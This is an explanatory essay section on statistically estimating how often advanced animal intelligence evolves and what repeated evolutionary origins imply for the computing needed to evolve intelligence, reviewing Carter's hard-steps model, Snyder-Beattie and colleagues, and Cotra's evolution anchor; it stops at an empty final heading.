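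## From a count of origins to a probability

Earth's history is a single trial, but statisticians have standard ways of turning even one count into a range of probabilities. These methods are useful for estimating how likely abilities like a crow's are to evolve, but almost useless for abilities like ours.

### The basic estimate

Suppose the last 560 million years or so of animal evolution could run again on many planets like Earth. Let λ be the average number of independent origins of advanced cognition in outside lineages per run. If origins happen at random and one origin doesn't affect the chance of another, the number in any single run follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly *k* origins is

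λ<sup>*k*</sup> × *e*<sup>−λ</sup> / *k*!

If λ is 2, for example, 27% of runs produce exactly two outside origins and 14% produce none.

We know *k* and want to estimate λ, so we need a prior, meaning a set of credences for λ before counting any animals. A common default is the Jeffreys prior, which gives each value of λ a weight proportional to 1/√λ. It leads to the same conclusion whether we describe origins by their rate or by the average wait between them. After the count, the weight on each value is proportional to λ<sup>*k* − 1/2</sup> × *e*<sup>−λ</sup>. The table gives the middle 95% of that distribution. The last column gives the chance of at least one outside origin on another planet of the same kind, which is 1 − (1/2)<sup>*k* + 1/2</sup>.

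| Outside origins | A way to reach this count | 95% interval for λ | Chance of at least one elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human-level intelligence | 0.0005 to 2.5 | 29% |
| 1 | Octopuses and their relatives only | 0.1 to 4.7 | 65% |
| 2 | Octopuses and birds | 0.4 to 6.4 | 82% |
| 3 | Octopuses, birds and dolphins | 0.8 to 8.0 | 91% |

The count leaves out our own lineage because we would find intelligence there however rare it was. If we included ourselves, the count for human-level intelligence would be one, and this selection effect alone would raise the lower limit for λ from almost zero to 0.1.

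With one or more origins, the choice of prior matters only moderately. A log-uniform prior, which gives every order of magnitude the same weight, would reduce the lower limits for one, two and three origins to about 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6. All three are far above the 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup> that Shulman and Bostrom imagined for human-level intelligence in their Hard Intelligence scenario.

If we count no outside origins, the result depends almost entirely on the prior, except for the upper limit on λ. If λ were 5, the chance of seeing no outside origin would be under 1%, so values that high are unlikely. But a count of zero is almost certain whether λ is one in a thousand or 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup>, so it can't help us choose between them. A log-uniform prior that stretches down to 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup> would leave us over 99% confident that λ is below one in a thousand. The 29% in the first row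 shouldn't be taken as an estimate, because it comes from the Jeffreys prior, which puts little weight on extremely small values.

The Poisson model allows the rate to vary over time, but it requires the origins to be independent. They would not be independent if clever animals competed with each other, or if one species prevented the rest from evolving intelligence. The intervals also apply only to planets that had the same luck that all of Earth's lineages shared. The count includes only living animals, and an extinct lineage as clever as crows would probably have left no sign of its intelligence, so the true number of origins may be higher.

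### Where to set the bar

How many origins we count depends on how clever an animal has to be to qualify. Coombs and Trestman, in *A Multi-Trait Embodied Framework for the Evolution of Brains and Cognition*, used a fairly low threshold. They compared 35 traits of the body, senses, brain, movement and behaviour across 17 animal lineages, and treated three as having complex cognition: vertebrates, cephalopods, and arthropods such as insects and spiders. These three share a set of features that is very rare elsewhere, including flexible limbs, sharp and mobile eyes, layered visual areas in the brain and fast movement.

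Coombs and Trestman took the number three as a premise, so their study can't confirm it. They found which traits go with complex cognition, and were surprised by how close the segmented worms came, with all 11 of the traits they call intermediate and four of the nine they call advanced. They also leave open whether complex brains evolved separately in the three lineages or came from a single ancestor. If the brains came from a single ancestor, none of the three is an independent origin.

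If the brains did evolve separately, two origins remain after we exclude our own lineage, the vertebrates, and λ is between 0.4 and 6.4. Honeybees and jumping spiders count as intelligent by this standard, but crows, parrots and dolphins add no separate origins because all vertebrates are one lineage. The estimate therefore measures how easily evolution produces fast, sharp-eyed animals that learn flexibly, and it is little help in judging how easily such animals go on to evolve a crow's intelligence.

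If we raise the standard to the kind of problem-solving that crows and octopuses have shown, most people would drop insects and spiders and add birds and possibly dolphins. The count becomes two, three or four, depending on whether dolphins qualify and whether crows and parrots are one origin or two. For a count of four, the interval is 1.4 to 9.5. If we instead require an animal to have passed a planning test as strict as the one for New Caledonian crows, octopuses no longer qualify, because nobody has given them such a test. If we require open-ended language, the count is zero.

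Researchers may also choose the bar to fit the animals. People had noticed that crows and octopuses were clever long before anyone asked how often "advanced cognition" had evolved, so the definition may just describe the cleverest animals available. Every planet with a civilisation has a second-cleverest lineage, and a bar set just below it guarantees a count of at least one. The estimate is more informative if researchers first set the bar at an ability that matters for independent reasons, then survey animals they didn't pick for their reputation.

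### How many lineages had the chance

The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that intelligence is improbable because so many lineages never evolved it. In a 1995 debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan, he pointed out that only one of more than 28 animal phyla (the broadest groups of animals) had evolved intelligence, with the cephalopods a doubtful second case. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) summarises another version of his argument, in which only one of about 50 billion species became intelligent.

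These fractions depend heavily on how we divide up the animals. Two successes among the 16 outside lineages that Coombs and Trestman compared is one in eight. Two among the roughly 33 phyla of bilaterally symmetrical animals outside our own is about one in 17. Cephalopods are only one of eight classes of molluscs, so a finer division would make success look rarer still, even though the evolutionary history is the same.

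The expected number of origins on a planet is the number of lineages multiplied by the chance for each. Dividing the animals into more lineages lowers the chance for each by the same factor, so the expected number stays the same. Suppose each of Mayr's 50 billion species had one chance in 50 billion of reaching human-level intelligence. The average would be one origin per planet, and about 63% of planets would have at least one. So an ability can evolve on most planets even if almost no species evolve it.

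The number of lineages matters when we apply the estimate to a planet unlike Earth. If we count two origins on Earth, the interval for a planet with a tenth as many lineages would fall to between 0.04 and 0.64. The estimate also depends on which lineages had a real chance of evolving intelligence. A sponge has no nerves and an adult mussel hardly moves, so we learn little from their failure about animals with good eyes and flexible limbs. If only lineages with those features had a real chance, a large share of them succeeded, and much of the difficulty lay in evolving the features.

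### Lineweaver's case against convergence

The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver uses a much stricter standard. In *Paleontological Tests* he adopts Sagan's working definition of human-like intelligence, the ability to build and operate radio telescopes, because that is the kind astronomers can search for. He was responding partly to Frank Drake, who conducted the first radio search for alien civilisations in 1960. Drake believed the fossil record showed brains growing steadily more capable in all kinds of animals, so a planet with enough time could produce many intelligent species.

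The main evidence for such a trend was a plot by Harry Jerison, the psychologist who introduced EQ. It shows relative brain size in several groups of vertebrates over 200 million years, and the highest lines climb steeply. Lineweaver objects that people chose to plot EQ because humans have an extreme value. Any trait chosen that way will show a rise in the ancestry of the species with the extreme value. As a parody, he drew a similar plot of nose length relative to body length, in which noses grow over 200 million years, ending with the elephant's. He also objects that one line in Jerison's plot can represent a single species and another can represent thousands. If every species had its own line, most would be flat.

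Both complaints are sound and are good reasons to leave our own lineage out of the count. But Lineweaver then redraws the plot without three other groups whose EQ rose after they separated from our line: dolphins, birds, and the hoofed mammals and carnivores. The remaining plot is flat outside the human lineage, and he takes this as evidence that most animals were under no pressure to evolve larger brains.

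That may be true of most animals, but the flat lines aren't evidence against convergence, because he removed the cases of convergence. The three groups aren't our ancestors, so the selection effect is no reason to discard them. He argues separately that they inherited so much genetic machinery from ancestors they shared with us that their larger brains weren't really independent. But if that machinery made large brains easy to evolve, then they are easy to evolve for animals that have it. If he is right, dolphins aren't evidence about aliens that never had the machinery, but they could still be evidence about what would happen if animal evolution ran again from the same starting point.

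Lineweaver's own parody illustrates the same point. He notes that tapirs, aardvarks and proboscis monkeys also evolved longer noses. These three outside origins are good evidence that a long nose isn't hard to evolve once an animal has a nose, but they don't show that life everywhere tends towards long noses.

Lineweaver's argument is stronger for human-level intelligence. By his dates, dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope. He also argues that we are more closely related to every species on Earth than to any alien, so if our relatives lack our kind of intelligence, we have even less reason to expect it elsewhere.

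The last argument assumes that relatedness matters most. Australian moles look and live much like other moles, although they are more closely related to kangaroos, because they face similar problems. An alien in circumstances like those of our ancestors might resemble us in intelligence more than an oyster does. Human-like intelligence hasn't converged on Earth, but a count of zero is compatible with an average of up to 2.5 outside origins per planet. Concluding that such intelligence is extremely rare requires a prior that already favors that conclusion or evidence besides the count.

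### Conway Morris and the Cosmic Zoo

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris reads the record in nearly the opposite way. He has catalogued many cases of convergence, such as sabre teeth in both placental cats and a group of relatives of marsupials, and flight in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. He infers that only a limited number of biological solutions work and that evolution reaches them repeatedly, so something like a human was to be expected. He still expects such life to be rare because he thinks few planets are suitable for complex life, hence the subtitle of his 2003 book, *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*.

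A catalogue of convergences is open to the same objection as Jerison's plot, because its author picks cases in which convergence occurred. It can show that convergence is common, but not that any particular trait is likely to converge. To judge that, we have to count how many times the trait itself evolved, and human-level intelligence evolved only once.

Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016), in *The Cosmic Zoo*, try to be more systematic. They go through the main innovations on the way to humans and ask which of three patterns fits each:

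- **Critical Path:** the innovation follows reliably once certain conditions are in place, though the conditions may take a very long time.
- **Random Walk:** the innovation needs an improbable event or series of events, so it may never happen and is unlikely to happen twice.
- **Many Paths:** many different combinations of changes can produce the same function, so one of them will probably occur, though nobody can say when.

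They add that an innovation can "pull up the ladder" by destroying the conditions for a repeat, much like preemption.

They compare their method to estimating a coin's bias from past flips. Image-forming vision evolved at least ten times, so they conclude that it was likely to evolve. They classify intelligence as Many Paths because it arose in several major groups with very different nervous systems. A Many Paths innovation should use a different mechanism each time it evolves, while a Critical Path innovation should look similar. Octopuses and vertebrates fit the Many Paths pattern well. Birds and mammals are in between, because their brains have similar circuits made mostly from different cells.

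Bains and Schulze-Makuch conclude from this that almost any world with life, a stable environment and enough time will have complex, animal-like organisms. If life starts easily, they argue, such organisms are common and we live in a "cosmic zoo". They expect the same functions to evolve again but not the same bodies, so unlike Conway Morris, they don't expect anything that looks human.

"Highly likely" is stronger than the counts alone can support. With two outside origins, the lower limit for λ is 0.4, which gives a 34% chance of at least one origin. And every origin of intelligence they cite came after the first animals with nerves. To cover the earlier stages, they argue that if animals had never existed, some other line of complex organisms, perhaps plants, would eventually have evolved muscles and brains. They point out that plants have specialised tissues, electrical signalling and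 some rapid movement. This is much weaker evidence than a second origin would be, because no plant has evolved anything like a brain, though the presence of animals may have prevented it.

Bains and Schulze-Makuch also don't go as far as Conway Morris on technology. They can't decide which pattern technological intelligence fits, and they say it might be rare. On their view, other planets could have many animals as intelligent as octopuses and crows but no technological species. Their view agrees fairly well with the Poisson estimate on how likely a primitive nervous system is to evolve into a crow's level of intelligence. Lineweaver's best arguments are about what comes after that.

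### Is the step from dolphin to human hard?

Since no lineage but ours has evolved human-level intelligence, some people have looked for evidence in timing instead. In a forum discussion of the paper by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, one commenter argued that humans appeared too soon after our common ancestor with dolphins for the last step to have been very hard.

That ancestor lived about 100 million years ago, and the commenter assumed that Earth would stay habitable for another billion years, which makes 1,100 million years in all. The argument compares two hypotheses:

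- **Easy:** human-level intelligence reliably appears after *N* million years of steady progress.
- **Hard:** the same *N* million years of progress are necessary, but after that a species still has to wait for an event with a tiny, constant chance per year.

Because humans exist, *N* can't be more than 100, and the commenter treated every value from 1 to 100 as equally likely. Under the easy hypothesis, the chance that humans appear in the hundredth million years is 1/100. Under the hard hypothesis, most planets never produce humans, but on those that do, the lucky event is equally likely at any time between *N* and 1,100. The chance that it falls in the hundredth million years is the average of 1/(1,100 − *N*) over those values of *N*, or about 0.00095.

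The ratio is 0.01 to 0.00095, or about 10.5 to 1 in favour of the easy hypothesis. The commenter gave 10 to 1 after rounding the smaller number up to 1/1,000, and also wrote an inequality sign the wrong way round, but neither makes much difference. Someone who began with even odds should now be about 91% confident that the step is easy.

The commenter then allowed a 20% chance that the deadline was much closer, only 200 million years after the common ancestor. Humans would then have arrived halfway through the available time, which isn't especially early. The chance under the hard hypothesis rises to

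0.8 × 0.00095 + 0.2 × 0.0070 = 0.0022

and the ratio falls to about 4.6 to 1, close to the commenter's figure of 4.5. This calculation is right if the closer deadline would apply to every planet like Earth. If it instead applied to a random fifth of such planets, those planets would produce very few of the civilisations under the hard hypothesis, because they have less time for a lucky event. The ratio would then be about 8.7 to 1.

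The result also depends on the starting date we choose. If our ancestors reached a dolphin's level only 20 million years ago, the ratio is about 50 to 1, as the commenter noted. If we start from the split with chimpanzees 6 million years ago, it is well over 100 to 1. But a later start also leaves out more of the evolution of human intelligence, and our ancestors may have been lucky during the part left out.

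Another commenter made much the same objection, that many species may get "pretty smart" and then get stuck. Some live alone and have little use for communication, some can't handle complex tools, and others would benefit little from being slightly smarter. Humans came from a lineage that happened to have nimble fingers, a social life and a suitable voice. Anyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve will belong to such a lineage, and there the last step to that intelligence may have been quick even if nearly every other lineage gets stuck.

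The reply was to count species instead of years. Suppose humans came from the third lineage to become pretty smart, and that about 30 would do so over Earth's habitable period. If almost all of them go no further, the one that does is equally likely to be any of the 30, so the chance that it is the third is 1/30, or 3.3%. If each has a one-in-three chance of going further, the chance that the third is the first to succeed is (2/3)<sup>2</sup> × 1/3, or 15%. That is 4.4 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis that going further is easier, although one in three is the value that best fits the outcome in hindsight.

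The objector thought "pretty smart" was too vague, since it might include elephants, seals, tigers and some dogs. The first commenter answered that a looser definition changes little. If 30 species have qualified so far, we should expect perhaps 300 in all, and humans still came from the first tenth. This is correct if clever species appear at a steady or rising rate and Earth has about a billion years left. But it also shows that counting species restates the timing argument, so we shouldn't multiply the two ratios together.

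The commenters were partly answering different questions. With a looser definition, perhaps one clever species in 30 reaches human level. Most clever species would then get stuck, as the objector expected, but a planet that produced 300 of them would almost certainly produce something like a human. Timing is evidence about the planet as a whole, and it favours an easy last step by a factor of roughly 5 to 10. That is enough to sway an undecided reader but would hardly affect someone with strong reasons to think that language was a fluke.

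### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter used timing to reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in 1983. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the Sun's total lifetime is about 10 billion years. Carter saw no reason for the pace of evolution to be related to the lifetime of a star, so he found it a strange coincidence that the two timescales were so close. If intelligence typically evolves much faster than stars age, we should expect the Sun to be young. If it typically takes far longer than a star lasts, most stars die before it appears. On the few planets where it does evolve, it usually won't do so near the start of the star's life.

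Suppose intelligence requires *n* hard steps in a fixed order. The chance of completing them all by time *t* is then roughly proportional to *t*<sup>*n*</sup>, so with several steps most successes come late. On planets that succeed, the average time left at the end is

*L* / (*n* + 1)

where *L* is the length of the habitable period. Carter assumed that about 5 of 10 billion years were left, which suggested one or two hard steps. Later models indicate that the brightening Sun will end complex life in about a billion years. If life could have begun 4.2 billion years ago, *L* is 5.2 billion years and *n* is about four.

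The estimate is sensitive to the time remaining. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites forecasts of up to 1.9 billion years, which would reduce *n* to about two. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) makes the same general point but cautions that fewer hard steps don't necessarily make intelligence more common, because a single step can be arbitrarily improbable.

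The model gives the number of hard steps but doesn't identify them. Carter suggested two candidates, the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain, presumably after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Other writers count a step as hard only if it happened just once. By that standard, the intelligence of a crow or an octopus can't be a hard step, but human intelligence still can.

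Carter's model also limits how many hard steps are likely to have happened since nervous systems evolved. On a planet where intelligence evolves, the hard steps tend to be spread over the whole time available, about a billion years apart if there are four. The lineages of octopuses and humans split perhaps 560 million years ago, and the period since then could contain one hard step or, less often, two. If the appearance of humans was the last of four hard steps, there is about a 35% chance that at least one of the other three happened in those 560 million years, and about a 7% chance that at least one happened in the last 100 million.

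So clever octopuses don't contradict Carter's argument, because most of the hard steps could lie before the first animals, with perhaps one more between apes and humans. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* places the "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes visible civilisations so rare, before the first central nervous systems.

### A Bayesian version of Carter's argument

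Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose the steps and estimated how hard each was likely to be. Their main candidates were the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and intelligence, meaning language and symbolic thought. They gave each an unknown average waiting time, with a log-uniform prior from about the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10<sup>10</sup> billion years. They then updated on the dates in the fossil record, taking into account that observers can exist only where every step succeeded in time.

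The dates rule out very short average waits but not long ones. A step that took a billion years on Earth probably doesn't take a million years on average. But on the rare planets with observers, we would expect the same history whether the average wait was a trillion years or a trillion trillion. Using all four steps, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues were 99.97% confident that a planet like Earth has less than a 1% chance of producing intelligence in time, and about 89% confident that the chance is below 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>.

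Much of this result comes from the prior. Before any fossil dates were included, the prior implied 82% confidence that the chance of intelligence evolving was below 1%, because four uncertain steps all have to succeed. Making intelligence reasonably likely would require capping the average wait for each step at about 4 billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that cap unrealistically strict, given how little biologists know about these steps. They also acknowledge that SIA would reverse their conclusion.

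The paper's discussion of second origins is its most relevant part for the period since nervous systems evolved. If a step has an average wait of β, the chance that it happens at least once more in a period τ is 1 − *e*<sup>−τ/β</sup>. Over the 560 million years since our ancestors split from those of octopuses, that chance is 43% if β is a billion years, and about one in 1.8 million if β is a million billion years. A second independent origin therefore rules out extremely long waits, which an earlier date for the first origin usually can't do. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make this argument for multicellular life, which evolved more than 40 times. It applies equally to the intelligence of crows and octopuses, provided that their brains evolved independently.

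It doesn't apply to intelligence as the paper defines it, because that definition requires language and no crow has language. But the definition creates another problem. The paper treats everything between sexual reproduction, at least 1.2 billion years ago, and the first human symbols as one event with a constant chance per year. That period included the origin of animals, nervous systems and brains, and a long series of fairly likely changes can take just as long as one very unlikely change. In a version of the analysis where the later steps had to wait for oxygen and for vertebrates on land, faster rates became more plausible, but over 60% of the weight stayed on rates that give intelligence less than one chance in a trillion.

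### An Earth that was not ready

Mills and colleagues question the coincidence that Carter set out to explain. Carter could think of no reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed if intelligence was easy to evolve. They reply that the Earth wasn't fit for humans for most of its history. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need air with at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen, and a fire in the open needs about 88%. The atmosphere reached such levels for good only about 400 million years ago, so humans could have lived here for only the last 9% or so of Earth's history. Microbes and plants had to produce the oxygen, and reactions with rock and volcanic gases used much of it up.

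They also doubt that the supposed hard steps happened only once. The first lineage to succeed may have prevented others from succeeding later, or other lineages may have succeeded and then died out. They give the example of *Paulinella*, an amoeba that acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 90 to 140 million years ago, separately from the ancestors of plants. Biologists know of only three such species. If those species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that this step had happened twice.

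In discussing human intelligence, Mills and colleagues point out that other animals also use tools, solve problems and learn socially. They also suggest that several human species may have been approaching our abilities before our species displaced them. The animal evidence supports their case for intelligence up to about the level of a crow. It supports their case much less for language and technology, because a step can be improbable even when the abilities it requires are common. Other human species would be weak evidence too, since they inherited most of their advantages from the same ancestors as we did.

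Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and their oxygen argument doesn't settle whether the last step was hard. If the atmosphere became suitable 400 million years ago and will remain so for another billion, humans arrived about 29% of the way through. That timing is unsurprising if the period contained a single hard step, because an arrival at any point would then be equally likely. It is just as unsurprising if large brains simply take a few hundred million years to evolve.

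## What repeated origins imply for the computing needed to evolve intelligence

Evolution reached human intelligence by trial and error, and a fast enough computer could search the same way. Shulman and Bostrom call this the argument from evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that make random changes to candidate designs, keep the ones that perform best, and repeat. A program that searched as much as evolution did should produce something as intelligent as a human unless evolution was extraordinarily lucky, and the repeated origins of intelligence limit how lucky it can have been.

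The argument needs an estimate of how much computing one run of evolution would take. Of the two well-known estimates, one is in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, and the other is in FLOPS, the number it performs per second.

### A billion years in one year

Shulman and Bostrom consider only the evolution since nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years, because a programmer with an electricity supply doesn't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. They count neurons because testing the candidates usually takes the most computing in an evolutionary algorithm, and testing an animal's intelligence means simulating its brain.

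About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10<sup>5</sup>, there would be 10<sup>24</sup> insect neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10<sup>25</sup>. Humans hardly affect the total, since the few million people alive before farming had fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> neurons combined. The total may be too high. *How many neurons are there?* (2018) estimates 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup>, in which case the simulation would need 10 to 100 times less computing.

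To fit a billion years into one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life. The speed it needs is therefore

10<sup>25</sup> neurons × FLOPS per neuron × 10<sup>9</sup>

The cost per neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes.

| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for the whole simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified models of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> |
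| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 10<sup>40</sup> |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOPS. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too small. To reach 10<sup>31</sup>, each simulated neuron would have to use only a thousandth of an operation per second, and every model they list uses more.

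The difference slightly strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would increase computing power by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, just enough to reach the printed lower end. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that a century would not be enough, which fits the recalculated figure of 10<sup>34</sup> better.

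### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to predict when transformative AI (TAI) would become affordable, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based her forecast on several biological comparisons, or anchors. The most expensive is the evolution anchor, the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons:

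10<sup>21</sup> animals × 10<sup>4</sup> FLOPS each × 10<sup>16</sup> seconds = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP

The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm. Nematodes are so numerous that Cotra estimates their combined computation at about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPS, slightly more than that of all human brains alive today. Humans have also been numerous for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary history. The calculation covers about 600 million years, rounded to the nearest power of ten.

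Cotra's figure is a total, so we can't compare it directly with Shulman and Bostrom's speeds. Over a year, or about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, their recalculated range comes to between 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP. Cotra's estimate is just below this range. She effectively assumes fewer neurons (a well-studied nematode has 302, which makes about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> in all) and about 33 FLOPS to simulate each one, close to what the least demanding models in the table need.

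### The cost of luck

Both estimates are for a single run on a single planet. Suppose intelligence evolves on only a fraction *p* of planets like the early Earth, and a simulation has the same chance of success. On average it would take 1/*p* runs to get one success, so the expected cost is

cost of one run × 1/*p*

Cotra's 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP becomes 10<sup>44</sup> if *p* is one in a thousand, and 10<sup>1041</sup> if *p* is 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup>, as in the Hard Intelligence scenario. In either case, we would find one successful run in our past. Ege Erdil raised this problem in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* and worried that it could make the whole estimate worthless. Someone who reasons by SIA would worry much less, because SIA strongly favours a large *p*.

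Evidence from intelligent animals limits part of the multiplier. We can divide evolution into three stages, each with a chance of success given that the previous stage succeeded. Then *p* is the product of the three chances, and the full multiplier, 1/*p*, is the product of three multipliers, one for each stage.

| Stage | Evidence about its difficulty | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the wormlike ancestor | None from these animals, since they all share this history | Unknown, but a simulation could start later |
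| From there to about crow level | Separate origins in octopuses and birds | Probably at most 3, or 10 if only octopuses count |
| From crow level to human level | Only indirect evidence, such as timing | Unknown |

The limits for the middle stage come from the lower ends of the Poisson intervals in the previous section. The lower ends give about a one-in-three chance of at least one outside origin if we count two on Earth, and about a one-in-ten chance if we count only one.

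If someone thought the middle stage might succeed on only one planet in 10<sup>20</sup>, the evidence from these animals reduces the computing that might be needed by about 19 or 20 orders of magnitude.

Counting several intelligent lineages in one evolutionary history lowers the estimate of the computing needed for each only slightly. Dividing 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP among three origins gives 3.3 × 10<sup>40</sup> each, and dividing it among four gives 2.5 × 10<sup>40</sup>. This reduction of about half an order of magnitude is smaller than the uncertainty about how many nematodes there are. The resulting figures are also for an animal like a crow or an octopus, not a human. Repeated origins are therefore useful for estimating the computing needed mainly because they rule out huge multipliers.

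### The parts that repeated origins leave open

Engineers may be able to skip the first stage by starting with something like the wormlike ancestor. According to *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, a simulation that starts with very simple ingredients needs few assumptions but a great deal of computing, while one that starts with complex animals needs less computing but requires its designers to understand those animals well. The paper suggests that the best compromise might be a digital counterpart of the first large multicellular organisms. But the designers could unknowingly leave out a lucky feature of the wormlike ancestor, and the simulation would then have to evolve it.

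For the last stage, Erdil suggested that the change from apes to humans, which took only a few million years, was too quick to be a hard step. The speed is good evidence for this only if the step could not have happened much earlier. If animals had been ready for 100 million years before the lucky change came, the wait was long even though the change itself was fast.

A commenter replied to Erdil that a longer run is far more useful than many separate ones. With *n* hard steps, a small chance of success grows with the *n*th power of the time available, as in Carter's model. To make success likely, a simulation therefore has to run longer by a factor of about

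(1/*p*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

Erdil used Robin Hanson's model of how far apart alien civilisations are, which implied that *p* is about 10<sup>−20</sup>. The simulation would then have to run 10<sup>20</sup> times as long if there were one hard step, 100,000 times as long if there were four, and 100 times as long if there were ten. In their 2023 review of criticisms, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt summarise the correction as anything from nothing to six orders of magnitude.

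An upper limit of six orders of magnitude is much tighter than one of a thousand, but it isn't firm. The value of *p* comes from a model of unobserved aliens. Erdil pointed out that in an infinite universe *p* could be arbitrarily small, and then even the *n*th root of 1/*p* has no upper limit. Running evolution for longer also doesn't help if it gets stuck with an unsuitable kind of nervous system.

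Engineers can also save their progress, which evolution on a planet cannot do. Suppose there are three stages and each succeeds one time in a thousand. Starting over after every failure would take a billion attempts on average. If the engineers copy each success and repeat only the stage that failed, they need about a thousand attempts at each stage. However, they would have to recognise a promising nervous system, which might look no different from a dead end until much later.

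### The cost of an environment

Cotra's anchor counts only the computation in animals' brains. Sempere (2022) objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that neurons respond to what an animal senses, so the simulation must also include the animals' environment. For example, a program that learns to play Go needs a simulated board.

Sempere's example of a world that takes little computing to simulate is the computer game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOPS. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running it for a billion years would take about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and that running an existing model of the atmosphere would take about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup>. Both are negligible beside the anchor of 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. But 10<sup>21</sup> worms would have to share one Minecraft world. If every worm needed that much computing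 for its own surroundings, the total would be about 5 × 10<sup>48</sup> FLOP, 50 million times the anchor.

The truth is probably much closer to the cheap end, because a worm doesn't need scenery. If the environment cost as much as all the neurons, the total would only double, and that would pay for a copy of Minecraft on every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that the best place to evolve intelligence is one that imitates nature closely. They suggest an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning instead of, say, fast reflexes. (Robots in the real world would avoid the cost of a simulation, but might need millions of years.)

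The highest estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt found is 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP, from a blogger who proposed simulating every atom in living things and their surroundings. Even this estimate allows only one operation per atom per second, which they consider far too little. If intelligence depended on that level of detail, a simulation of evolution would be useless for judging what is feasible for engineers.

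Erdil tried to avoid such choices by starting from the energy the Earth receives. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, which limits how much computing any process can do with a given amount of energy. After allowing for living things being less efficient than this limit allows, Erdil estimated about 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of the human brain and body and got 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP.

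These lower figures depend on how much of the energy is assumed to have gone into computing. If a brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS on 20 watts, all the energy in Erdil's calculation would support about 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP. A limit of 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> is right only if less than about one joule in three million went into computing of that kind. Such limits apply only to what life itself computed. A simulation could exceed them, because simulating a process can take far more energy than the process itself.

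### Evolution's inefficiency

A deliberate search for intelligence could need much less computing than evolution did, because natural selection does not specifically favor intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of natural selection's power goes to other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. In dangerous environments, natural selection may work against intelligence, since an animal that dies young has little time to benefit from learning. A programmer could avoid all this and set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom think this could reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and say they have no good way to choose between these numbers.

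Cotra adds that natural populations are probably far larger than an efficient search would need. She also compares the anchor with AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Training it took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which she estimates is less than a second's worth of animal evolution. If AI needed as much computation as evolution to reach each level of ability, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. This is strong evidence that some abilities need far less computation than evolution used to produce them, though StarCraft is a narrow skill.

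One reason for the difference is that engineers mostly don't use evolutionary algorithms. They train neural networks by calculating how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect its performance, then adjusting all of them at once. In evolution, changes arise at random and are kept or lost depending on which animals survive. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* reported in 2021 that evolutionary algorithms had brought only limited improvements to machine learning.

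10<sup>41</sup> FLOP is therefore an upper limit on the computing needed for AGI only if evolution's inefficiency raises the estimate by more than luck and the environment could lower it. Cotra put the chance that transformative AI would need more computing than her evolution anchor at about 10%. She thought 25% was defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. Her reasons were mostly about engineering, and she did not include a multiplier for luck. The anchor is better treated as a rough estimate of how much computing animal brains have done than as a guaranteed limit.

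### Training compute in late 2026

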